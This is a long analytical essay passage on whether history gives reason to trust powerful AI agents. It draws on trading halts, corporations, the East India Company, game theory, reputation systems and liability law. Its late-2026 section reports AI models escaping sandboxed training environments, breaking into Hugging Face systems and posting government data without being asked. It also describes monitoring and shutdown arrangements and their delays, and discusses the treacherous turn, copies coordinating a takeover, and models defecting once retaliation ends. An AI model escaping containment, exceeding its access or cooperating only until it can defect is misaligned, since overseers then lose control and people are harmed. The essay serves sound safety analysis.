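On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American shares lost nearly $1 trillion of market value within minutes, then regained most of it within half an hour. According to a report on this "flash crash" published that September by staff of the two main US market regulators, a fund company had started a program at 2:32 pm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

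Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program responded to this volume as it would to a busy market, by selling faster. No program's goal required a crash, and each did roughly what its owners had designed it to do.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price of the contracts began to recover. Individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes, and some sold for a penny while others sold for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from normal. Economists still argue about the cause, and some think the regulators blamed the fund company too much. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao,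 pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market, including on that day.

Defenders of the argument from precedent have a good example in the five-second pause. It worked without any information about why prices were falling, and no person could have acted so quickly. Within weeks regulators approved a similar safeguard for individual shares, which halted trading for five minutes whenever a price moved 10% in five minutes. They later replaced it with price bands outside which shares cannot trade.

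Trading halts can also do harm. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 of them, many in funds that traders could no longer value because the shares inside them had also stopped trading. Stock exchanges are also unusually easy to stop. An exchange can close for five seconds with almost no disruption, and its managers can cancel bad trades. The operators of a power grid or a missile battery have neither advantage. In addition, none of the programs in the flash crash tried to keep trading through the pause.

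### Why corporations have not taken over

Corporations are a better precedent for powerful AI than dogs or trading programs, because some of them can do things far beyond any individual and can plan for years. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, uses them to attack a common argument that AI could end civilisation, or pose an "existential risk" (x-risk). As Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lays it out, the argument has three steps:

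1. AI systems more capable than people will probably pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably be so bad that achieving them would leave a future about as worthless to people as an empty universe.
3. The systems will be able to take control, either suddenly or by gathering power over time.

Grace then replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the argument. Corporations pursue goals because doing so makes money. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals people would want it to have, and one that pursued only revenue might profit for years before doing enormous harm. Corporations can also draw on far more intelligence and resources than one person, so by this reasoning they should gradually take over. The problems this describes are real, but few people expect a corporation to wipe out humanity, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

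Some of Grace's other objections concern limited power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's power comes mostly from knowledge and institutions that other people built, and from being allowed to use them. An AI system's power would likewise depend on what people let it do. Intelligence alone also would not make it as powerful as a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann.

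In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares corporations with AIs far more capable than any person. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, accepts that a corporation can beat any individual at work that divides easily. Boeing, for example, designs better airliners than any one engineer could. Strategy is harder to divide, so a company the size of Microsoft could have hired a very strong player of the board game Go in 2010, but could not have combined its employees into one who beat the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against a worldwide team that voted on its moves.

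A corporation is also limited by how fast its people think. It may finish a large job sooner than one person could by dividing the work, but it cannot react to a surprise faster than its people can, and it usually reacts much more slowly. Its employees and directors have their own interests and can refuse to carry out a plan that would kill them too. Executives may hold back for fear of personal liability. The corporation also has to deal with rivals, governments, trading partners and the public, which are all as fast and as clever as it is.

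For comparison, Yudkowsky uses a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might think much faster than people, improve its own workings, and run as many copies of itself as its computers allowed, all cooperating perfectly. It might invent tactics that no person has thought of. Once it was strong enough, it would have no reason to bargain with anyone.

Most of these differences fit the measures of limited power. Thinking speed determines whether others can respond in time, perfectly coordinated copies remove the protection we get when systems fail separately, and a corporation's equals are the ones who stop it and make it pay. Yudkowsky's list also includes a paperclip maximizer's desire to kill everyone, which concerns its goals rather than its power. Grace disputes, among other things, whether a real AI system would have such a goal.

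Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied to Grace in 2022, arguing mainly that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. A corporation contains a small share of the world's people, and those people agree only partly about what they want and have trouble coordinating. AI systems don't have these limits. Jenner and Treutlein also thought it was a mistake to ask whether an AI slightly more capable than a person could take over. They argued that developers will keep building stronger systems as long as people want harder things done, so eventually some system will be strong enough to take over.

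Grace had anticipated such replies. If corporations are harmless because they consist of people, or because they are not clever or coherent enough, then the original argument needs to include that reason and explain why AI will be different. This is a fair demand, and meeting it adds the premise that AI systems will escape the limits that have held corporations. That premise could be false of a system released today and true of one released in five years, and developers can influence whether it becomes true in the meantime.

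The strength an AI would need to take over also changes with the strength of its opponents. One response to Jenner and Treutlein was that soldiers have become far deadlier over the centuries without any soldier becoming able to seize a country alone. Fewer than 200 Spaniards began the conquest of the Inca empire in 1532. A modern platoon would be much stronger than they were, but it would face modern armies. If AI strengthens the people and programs that guard against it, a more capable AI may be no closer to taking over. This depends heavily on whether AI systems would side with one another. Soldiers who plan a coup have to find others willing to join them and keep quiet, which is one reason coups often fail. Copies of one model might be able to recruit one another and keep the plan secret much more easily.

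### Governments and the East India Company

Governments are larger and more powerful than corporations, so corporations may be the wrong precedent for the most powerful AI. Governments also have a worse record. They have built thousands of nuclear weapons and have come close to using them by mistake. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. But no government has ruled the whole world, and none has lasted forever.

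The comparison with governments also suggests that corporations are safe partly because governments restrain them. No company has a nuclear arsenal, for instance, because no state would allow it. The world might look quite different if corporations had nobody above them, as was nearly the case in part of India for about a century.

Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1757 the Company's army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and the Company replaced him with a man it chose. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whose forces it had also beaten, granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company, a business with shareholders in London, now governed tens of millions of people. A letter from Calcutta took roughly six months to reach London by ship, so anyone in London who questioned a decision could expect to wait a year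 for an answer.

Drought struck Bengal in 1769, and the Company kept collecting the land tax through the famine that followed. Officials at the time thought a third of the population had died, perhaps ten million people, though some historians now put the number closer to one million. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported to the directors that the taxes for 1771 had exceeded those for 1768, the year before the drought.

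Parliament brought the Company under control slowly. In 1773, when the Company needed a government loan of £1.4 million to stay solvent, Parliament passed a first law to regulate it. Parliament created a board to supervise the Company in 1784, took away most of its trading monopoly in 1813 and ended its commercial business in 1833. The Crown took over the government of India only in 1858, 93 years after the emperor's grant.

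The Company was no faster or cleverer than other corporations, and it was made up of people, most of whom did not balk at what it was doing. This suggests that human employees alone are not much of a safeguard, at least when the victims are strangers. The case fits Yudkowsky's point about equals much better, because the Company did its greatest harm where nobody nearby could stop it. Defenders of the argument from precedent can say that Parliament won in the end, but it acted largely for British reasons, and by then the people of Bengal had suffered irreparable losses.

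### Agents that need people

The Company was also vulnerable because it could not function without Indians. They grew the crops that it taxed and made up most of its army, which had about 200,000 soldiers by the early nineteenth century. When much of its Bengal Army rebelled in 1857, the Company lost control of a large part of northern India, and Parliament abolished its rule the following year.

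*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people's interests in large part because they need people. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because economies and states depend on their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Someone can buy a coffee because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to provide it, and because the customer has earned money by doing something useful for others.

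If AI does the work instead, this second kind of influence disappears and the first gets weaker. Workers have no leverage in a strike if their employer doesn't need them. A government that taxes AI companies' profits has less reason to care what its citizens think than one that taxes citizens' wages. Companies that insist on human supervision lose business to companies that don't, and the winners can spend their profits on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but lose their say over the economy, and a worse one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Either outcome could happen without any AI system seizing power or breaking a law.

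This matters for the argument from precedent because nobody designed the dependence on human labour. People built courts, regulators and trading halts and could build them again for AI, but that dependence was always there. A list of what makes corporations safe could easily leave it out because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, its importance is hard to recognise when nobody has seen it absent.

Oil-exporting states provide some evidence about what happens when rulers need their citizens less. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic, as one would expect if rulers who can sell oil need taxpayers less. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, after following countries over much longer periods and finding no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy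 when it found oil and remained one. Perhaps good institutions survive when rulers need citizens less, provided the institutions are already in place, but even oil states need people to run their ministries and armies.

Being needed also protects people less than Kulveit and colleagues sometimes suggest. The East India Company depended on Bengal's farmers but let enormous numbers of them starve, and slave owners depended entirely on the people they enslaved. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that institutions have done terrible things, but answer that these institutions still needed people, so people kept some influence and institutions that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. That collapse can take a very long time, as it did with slavery. A related criticism is that institutions were never well aligned with human interests, and that people have prospered anyway.

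Critics also question whether the danger is new. They argue that people could tell obedient AI systems to protect human interests, even in an economy that no longer needed human work. On this view, the final loss of control still requires AI systems that disobey, which is the familiar alignment problem. Kulveit and colleagues deny that aligning each system with its developers' intentions would be enough, because a system can do what its owner wants in a competition that leaves everyone with less influence. Their position seems stronger here, since an army of obedient robots would be safe for its commander and could make everyone else's consent unnecessary.

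*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this and another gradual scenario, and notes that such accounts assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Governments or companies could interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this hard, and they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

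### AI in late 2026

The largest harm that AI could do has grown. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Actual harm has been far smaller than that ability would allow. In July, during internal tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In late September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still called this the most severe event the company had seen.

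The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to work on responding faster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the new arrangements on 18 August. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

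On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that was supposed to be closed. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The company said it would resume only when confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

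During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety evidence before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. OpenAI described full safety cases, the structured arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use, as an aspiration for now. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November OpenAI's most advanced training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

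With a working 35-second stop, the new system would have cut the model's time on 20 September from up to 168 minutes to less than 19. Almost all of those 19 minutes went on noticing the problem and getting a person to respond, so a faster switch would save very little time. Nineteen minutes is much shorter than the East India Company's year, but much longer than the flash crash took to wipe out most of its trillion dollars. OpenAI's pause also shows that a leading developer can still stop its own most capable systems and is sometimes willing to, but the pause was voluntary and lasted less than two weeks.

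All copies of a model have the same weights, so they share the same faults. But a company that runs every copy on its own computers can correct or switch them all off at once, which a dog breeder cannot do with a breed. The company loses that advantage if it publishes the weights or somebody steals them. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. That would help with speed, since people cannot watch every step. It would help less if the models doing this work came from the same family as the models they were guarding against and had the same blind spots.

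Monitoring also takes computing power. In August OpenAI said it used roughly 20% as much as the work being monitored, and a company in a hurry might try to avoid that. Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition to weaken such limits, though OpenAI has so far been adding to them.

How much harm people can undo depends on what the agents access. In one of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September, its agents found information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. The information was already public, so the commission had nothing to retrieve. If it had been confidential, a 35-second stop could have limited how much the agents posted, but it could not have retrieved copies people had already made.

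## Repeated interaction

A lender learns something about a borrower who repays nine small loans, much as a handler learns about a dog from its searches. These repayments are repeated trials, which help people predict what an agent will do. If the borrower also hopes for an eleventh loan, she has a reason to repay the tenth. The prospect of further loans makes the arrangement a repeated interaction, which can change what the agent does, because it will lose something later if it behaves badly now. The nine repayments are much less reassuring if the tenth loan is a hundred times larger, or if the borrower is leaving for good the next morning.

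People deal with strangers and companies on this basis every day. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson expects the same to work with robots. He points out that trade, contract, law and treaties keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently. The other party has to know what behaviour to expect and speak a language people can translate, but it need not share their values.

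### When cooperation pays

Game theorists study such dealings with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, which means betraying the other. If both cooperate, each gets a reward R, and if both defect, each gets a smaller amount P. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, which is more than R, and the cooperator gets S, which is less than P. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

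Suppose instead that the game continues, and that an agent values a point in the next round at δ times a point now. This weight is below 1 if the agent is impatient or if the game may end. The agent's partner cooperates until the agent first defects, and then defects for ever. An agent that always cooperates gets

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects now gets T once and P in every later round, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

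R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. An agent that cares equally about all rounds would cooperate if each round had at least an even chance of leading to another. If the agent could one day take 100 points instead of 5, the threshold on that day would be 97/99, or about 0.98, and the game would have to last about 50 rounds on average to make cooperation worthwhile. If the threatened punishment were milder than permanent retaliation, the threshold would be at least as high.

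All this assumes that the partner can still retaliate. If the betrayal leaves the partner helpless, and the agent therefore gets at least R in every later round, defecting brings at least T + δR/(1 − δ). This exceeds the return from cooperating by at least T − R for any value of δ, so even a very patient agent does better by defecting.

A known last round causes a similar problem. If both players know that the game ends after round ten, neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round. Since both will defect in round ten, neither can reward good conduct in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Human players, however, often cooperate early on, and between 10% and 20% still do so in the last round. Experimenters can avoid the problem by ending the game at random, as *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. *CoopEval* also proves that rational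 players can sustain cooperation if δ is high enough, but notes that the same players could equally well settle into defecting for ever.

Unlike a muzzle, the threat of lost business works only on an agent that cares about later rounds and knows what its partner will count as a betrayal. This weakens the claim that safety comes from outside the agent's internal representations. Baier's babysitter, who painted the nursery purple, may have badly wanted to keep his job without realising that the paint would put it at risk. Hanson's condition that the other party must know what behaviour to expect is therefore more demanding than it looks, because the two sides must share at least the concepts that define their bargain.

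### Garages, dogs and payroll programs

Suppose a garage makes $100 on an honest service and $400 if it charges for a part it never fits. If cheated customers always find out and never return, P is zero and the threshold is 300/400, or 0.75. A garage whose customers mostly live nearby will probably do honest work, while one beside a motorway has less reason to. If only a quarter of cheated customers find out, the threshold rises to about 0.92.

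Customers can improve the garage's incentives by paying more. An extra $100 per service raises the honest profit to $200 and the dishonest one to $500, which lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.6 if cheated customers always find out. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained in 1981 how such a premium can maintain quality without court enforcement. A firm also has no fixed last round, since its owner can sell its good name when they retire. But Volkswagen cheated on emissions for years despite having millions of customers and a famous name, presumably because it expected nobody to find out.

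A detection dog gets a toy or some food for a find, and the handler can withhold it. The rats that APOPO trains to find mines became less accurate when the food stopped. But a dog probably works from habit and the expectation of a reward within seconds, without comparing that reward with a month of future ones. This makes it a poor example of strategy but a safer partner, because it has no reason to behave differently just before it retires.

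A payroll program has no incentive to behave well, but it doesn't need one because it gains nothing by paying the wrong person. The company that sells it wants customers to renew their contracts, so the repeated game is between people. AI agents are harder to classify because they may have something to gain from bad conduct, unlike the payroll program, and may not have a reputation to lose, as the garage does.

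### The price of a new name

An agent can have a reputation worth protecting only if others can recognise it from one occasion to the next, somebody remembers what it did, and a bad record harms it. The internet made such recognition much harder. Friedman and Resnick (2001) point out in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that people who can easily get a new identity can misbehave without reputational consequences.

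Reputation still matters to people who have built one up. Friedman and Resnick describe an eBay seller who, after a mix-up, sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked them not to leave a negative comment. Newcomers have to earn a good reputation. A seller might post goods to an established buyer immediately but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send a card first and hope that the other would send one back.

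In their model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma with random partners, and a fraction α of the players leaves after each round, to be replaced by newcomers. If names are permanent, players can cooperate almost all the time by defecting only against those who recently broke the rules. If names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so established players have to make newcomers "pay their dues" by defecting against them some of the time. Even a low rate of mistakes rules out any arrangement that does much better. If full cooperation is worth 1 per round, the best that a large population can achieve is about

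1 − α/(2 − α).

When a tenth of the players leave each round, this is about 0.95. Almost all of the 5% shortfall comes from newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

An entry fee high enough to deter rich cheats would also keep out honest players who are poor. Friedman and Resnick prefer to have a trusted intermediary give each person one name per community, using encryption so that even the intermediary doesn't know which name belongs to whom. A cheat could then start again only as someone everyone distrusts. A similar scheme could tie AI agents to the people behind them, though the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described work on identities for agents as at an early stage.

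### Copies, sessions and versions

*AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, whose weights stay the same until developers retrain it, from an agent, a particular set-up of instructions and tools that may last for only one task. The same set-up can run as thousands of copies, so a customer who refuses to deal again with the copy that misled her will meet an identical one tomorrow. She can instead avoid the model, as people avoid a restaurant chain after finding one dirty kitchen. That is a serious threat to the company, but it deters a copy only if the copy cares what happens to the others.

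Many AI sessions also begin without any memory of earlier ones. According to *Synergy* (2026), an agent without a lasting identity meets every partner as a stranger, and each relationship ends with the session. This may matter less than it seems, because the partner needs memory to retaliate, but the agent only needs to expect retaliation. It can do that from a written record or by reasoning about its situation. Developers are also building agents with stored memories and fixed identities, and *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) notes that an agent can continue beyond a chat or even the model version it started on.

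Frequent replacement is a harder problem to solve. AI companies often replace a model within months. If a model's behavior takes this into account, its situation resembles a repeated game with a known last round. Its successor may also inherit its good reputation without behaving the same way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. In games that test cooperation, GPT-4o mini cooperated 50% of the time and the later GPT-5 nano 1.5%, while cooperation rose from 8% to 57% between earlier and later Google Flash models. A business that switched to a newer model because the old one had been a good partner could therefore have found the new one much less cooperative.

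An AI model's behavior mostly affects its developer's reputation rather than its own. Developers have lasting names, customers who remember and a lot of money to lose, so they have good reason to train and test their models carefully. Sellers of payroll software have a similar incentive, because they want to keep their customers. But a seller's incentive protects customers only as far as the seller controls the product. If training leaves a model with goals of its own, those goals may not include keeping the developer's customers.

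Some agents have no known developer or owner. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, examined 157 days of agents' payments on 16 blockchains, where anyone can open an account without giving a name. They counted 66 million transactions worth $6.1 million, averaging about nine cents each. One person can therefore run hundreds of accounts that praise one another. Ramji and colleagues propose rating a seller by how it is connected, through past payments, to sellers the buyer already trusts. In simulations, a cheat had to spend an amount equal to 20% of buyers' total spending to manipulate these ratings, making them about 23 times as hard to manipulate as those from a standard method.

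*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses a problem that accurate ratings would not solve. A good reputation brings an agent more business, which makes the reputation worth more but also gives the agent more to steal. Suppose an agent earns a fee of 1% on the money it handles each week and could steal half of that money. One theft would be worth 50 weeks of fees. If the agent could then open a new account and win back its old volume of business in five weeks, stealing would pay however much it valued the future.

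Gatta and colleagues consider making agents post a deposit that they forfeit if they cheat. In this example, a deposit of half the money handled would cancel the gain from theft. But deposits tie up honest agents' money, and somebody has to decide when an agent has cheated. The stakes are small at nine cents a payment, but they would grow if people let such agents manage their savings.

### Language models in repeated games

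Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models respond to the chance of future rounds as the theory predicts. They entered models in tournaments alongside simple programmed strategies, such as tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. The payoffs were the 5, 3 and 1 used above, with 0 for a betrayed cooperator. The researchers told the models the probability that a match would end after any given round. When that probability was 10% or 25%, δ could be as high as 0.9 or 0.75, but when it was 75%, δ could be no more than 0.25, which is below the threshold of 0.5.

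| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini followed the incentives, while GPT-4o mini cooperated most when the incentive to do so was weakest. High scorers multiplied at the expense of low scorers, and in the tournament with the shortest matches Gemini grew from two of the 24 players to 16 while GPT-4o mini died out. Each tournament ran only once, and the mix of opponents changed during it, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of δ. It does suggest that the more strategic player is not always the one to rely on. A partner could have counted on GPT-4o mini to cooperate in all three tournaments, but needed to know how long the match was likely to last before relying on Gemini.

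Affonso had models play ten-round games in which they knew which round was the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, more than 54% of the time in every round up to the ninth, and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated nearly 100% of the time in the first round and 57% of the time in the last, where it cooperated far more than people do. GPT-5 nano hardly ever cooperated. Opus may have treated cooperation as worthwhile in itself, or it may not have applied the reasoning about last rounds. Affonso could not tell which, and ran only one trial of each pairing for the leading models.

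Not every model changes its behaviour in the last round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a much smaller model kept contributing to a shared pot in the final round at almost every setting, even though the instructions pointed that round out. The ability to recognise that a threat no longer applies may therefore come with greater capability. Hiding the number of rounds seems to help sustain cooperation. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that models that didn't know how many rounds there would be cooperated about 90% of the time throughout all 15.

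Tewolde and colleagues compared ways of getting six models to cooperate when each was told to maximise its own points. In single rounds, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, almost always defected. On a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average payoff was 7%. It rose to 59% when models played repeatedly with the same partner, with an 80% chance of another round. When partners changed each round and models were shown one another's records, the average was 32%. It fell to 23% when they were also shown the records of their partners' earlier partners.

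Changing the chance of another round between 70% and 90% made little difference to models that kept the same partner in the prisoner's dilemma. With that experiment's payoffs, the threshold for cooperation to be worthwhile is 50%, so it could be worthwhile at every setting tested, and the small difference is weak evidence that the models disregarded future rounds. The result with changing partners is harder to explain, because the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with a newcomer who had no record. In a market where anyone can easily take a new name, that behavior would reward people for doing so.

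Contracts that made players compensate one another did better than repetition, at 80%. This suggests that such contracts could do more than reputation to keep AI agents honest with one another, at least where somebody can enforce them.

### Shared reserves and budgets

Two-player games leave out the common problem of bad conduct that may hurt a whole group a little instead of one partner a lot. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model draw electricity from a shared reserve that refilled fastest at intermediate levels. The researchers told each copy to maintain its own supply over time. The copies couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken. The researchers repeated the experiment with small models from OpenAI and Google and with xAI's Grok 4.3.

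All three models preserved the reserve when demand didn't exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, the copies' early requests averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace, and by rounds five to seven the reserve had fallen below its most productive level, leaving the copies with less electricity. They could have reduced some of their demand, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely selfish players with a δ of 0.95 would have preserved the reserve. The models behaved as if they cared much less about the future than that, although their instructions gave them good reason to care. Being identical also didn't help the copies coordinate, at least when they couldn't communicate.

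People have often sustained shared fisheries and pastures through monitoring, quotas and penalties that rise with each offence. Agents with such tools may not use them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery could write laws and vote on them. When the fishery could not support all five, they readily drafted laws to remove members but almost never passed them, even though doing so would have saved the group. A group of agents can therefore know how to prevent a collapse and still let it happen, though most people would find this reluctance to remove members attractive.

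*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five recent models as agents in 77 scenarios where different users had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging code before a deadline. It compared a team in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everyone.

Teams did worse in all four settings. In the computing-budget setting, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other completed 30% of the most valuable work possible, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent. Teams that could not message each other completed 7%. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

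Many of these failures came from agents that waited for somebody else to act or placed a group order before reading the messages about it, and most were not betrayals. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed gave the user what they had asked for. Paliskara and colleagues didn't test whether the agents would behave better if they expected to meet again, so the results provide little evidence about the incentives in a long relationship. They do show that an agent can be a poor partner without trying to cheat anyone, and the threat of retaliation would not make it read its messages.

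### Cooperation that lasts while it pays

Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour in the tenth round is a harmless example of something that worries many AI researchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for when an AI behaves well while people can still stop it, then pursues other goals once they can't. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this to *King Lear*, in which the two elder daughters declare boundless love for their father until he gives them his kingdom.

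The prisoner's dilemma shows why a long record of cooperation gives little assurance that an agent will keep cooperating. An agent that cooperates only while doing so benefits it acts exactly like a loyal one as long as δ stays above the threshold. It may defect when the temptation grows or the other side loses the ability to retaliate, and by then it may be too late to respond. Arbital applies this to an AI far stronger than people, which would not have to play the repeated game if it could "simply disassemble the other agent". No such system exists today, but a weaker agent might still escape retaliation on a particular occasion because nobody will trace a theft to it, or because its developers plan to retire it next week.

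There is little evidence that such behaviour arises by itself. Evaluators in a US research programme built a simple environment that rewarded an agent for behaving well under observation and misbehaving afterwards. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the agents they trained by reward never learned to do this. The evaluators could easily produce similar behaviour by tampering with the training data or by training an agent to imitate an example. The agents were far simpler than today's language models, so the reward-trained agents' failure to learn the behaviour is only mildly reassuring.

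Hanson responds to such fears by arguing that people and robots should live intermingled and use the same institutions, so that many alliances include both. A robot that wanted to cheat people would then also have to fear other robots. This would help if those robots would lose from the cheating, but much less if they would gain from it too.

Hanson also mentions horses, which did badly when cars replaced them because most horses' work no longer covered the cost of keeping them. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1915 and about three million in 1960. Their owners had stopped needing them, and the horses had no way to retaliate. This happened without the horses breaking any bargain or the owners planning a betrayal.

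## Legal accountability

Legal accountability means that courts can make someone identifiable pay for the harm an agent does, or punish them for it. A pedestrian hit by a company's van can sue, even though she can't take her business elsewhere as a cheated customer could.

Legal accountability makes reliance safer in two ways. Compensation covers some of the victim's loss, and the prospect of paying it gives whoever can prevent the harm a reason to do so. A society can have one without the other. New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries out of a public scheme since 1974 and bars most lawsuits over them, so victims get money even if no careless person pays. A prison sentence may deter the next offender but doesn't compensate the victim.

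In familiar cases, deterrence mostly works on a person who controls the agent that does the harm, so it doesn't have to work on the agent itself.

### A goring ox and a tame elephant

In the Book of Exodus, the owner of an ox that gores someone to death goes free the first time, but the ox is killed. If the ox had gored before and its owner ignored a warning, he may also be put to death, or pay a ransom instead. English judges later developed a milder rule from the same distinction. The keeper of a dog or another tame animal had to pay for an injury only if he knew that this particular animal had a dangerous tendency. People call this the "one free bite" rule, although an owner who had seen his dog lunge at visitors might be liable for its first bite.

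Keepers of wild animals had no such excuse. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a trained elephant called Bullu had gone after a barking dog and knocked down a fairground booth with a performer inside. The English judge thought Bullu might in practice be "no more dangerous than a cow", but he held the circus liable just as if it had let loose a wild elephant.

Because animals don't understand the law, both rules work by giving keepers a reason to prevent harm, whether by buying a muzzle, mending a fence or getting rid of the animal. But the rule for tame animals also gives keepers a reason not to find out whether their dogs are dangerous. Most American states now make owners pay for a first bite too.

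Making AI developers liable only for dangers they knew about would give them the same bad incentive. A company that tested its model thoroughly and published the results would supply evidence against itself, while one that hardly tested could plead ignorance. A rule like the one for elephants avoids this, because the keeper is liable whether or not they knew of the danger. A clean record is also no defence under that rule, which seems right for agents that may behave differently when they recognise a test.

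### Fines, prison and the end of a firm

A court can fine a corporation but cannot jail it. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American penalties for using software to cheat on emissions tests. Shareholders bear the loss from a fine like this, though most of them knew nothing about the software. The fine works only if they or the directors they elect then watch the engineers more closely.

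Courts can also punish officers personally. One Volkswagen manager, Oliver Schmidt, got seven years in prison. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain because rats had got into a warehouse in Baltimore. Prosecutors didn't have to show that he had meant to break the law, only that he had the authority to prevent the violation and had failed to. He was fined $250, but the precedent gave other executives a reason to ask about sanitation in their own warehouses.

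The heaviest penalty for a corporation is one that ends it. A jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. It had employed about 85,000 people, most of whom had never worked on Enron's accounts. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

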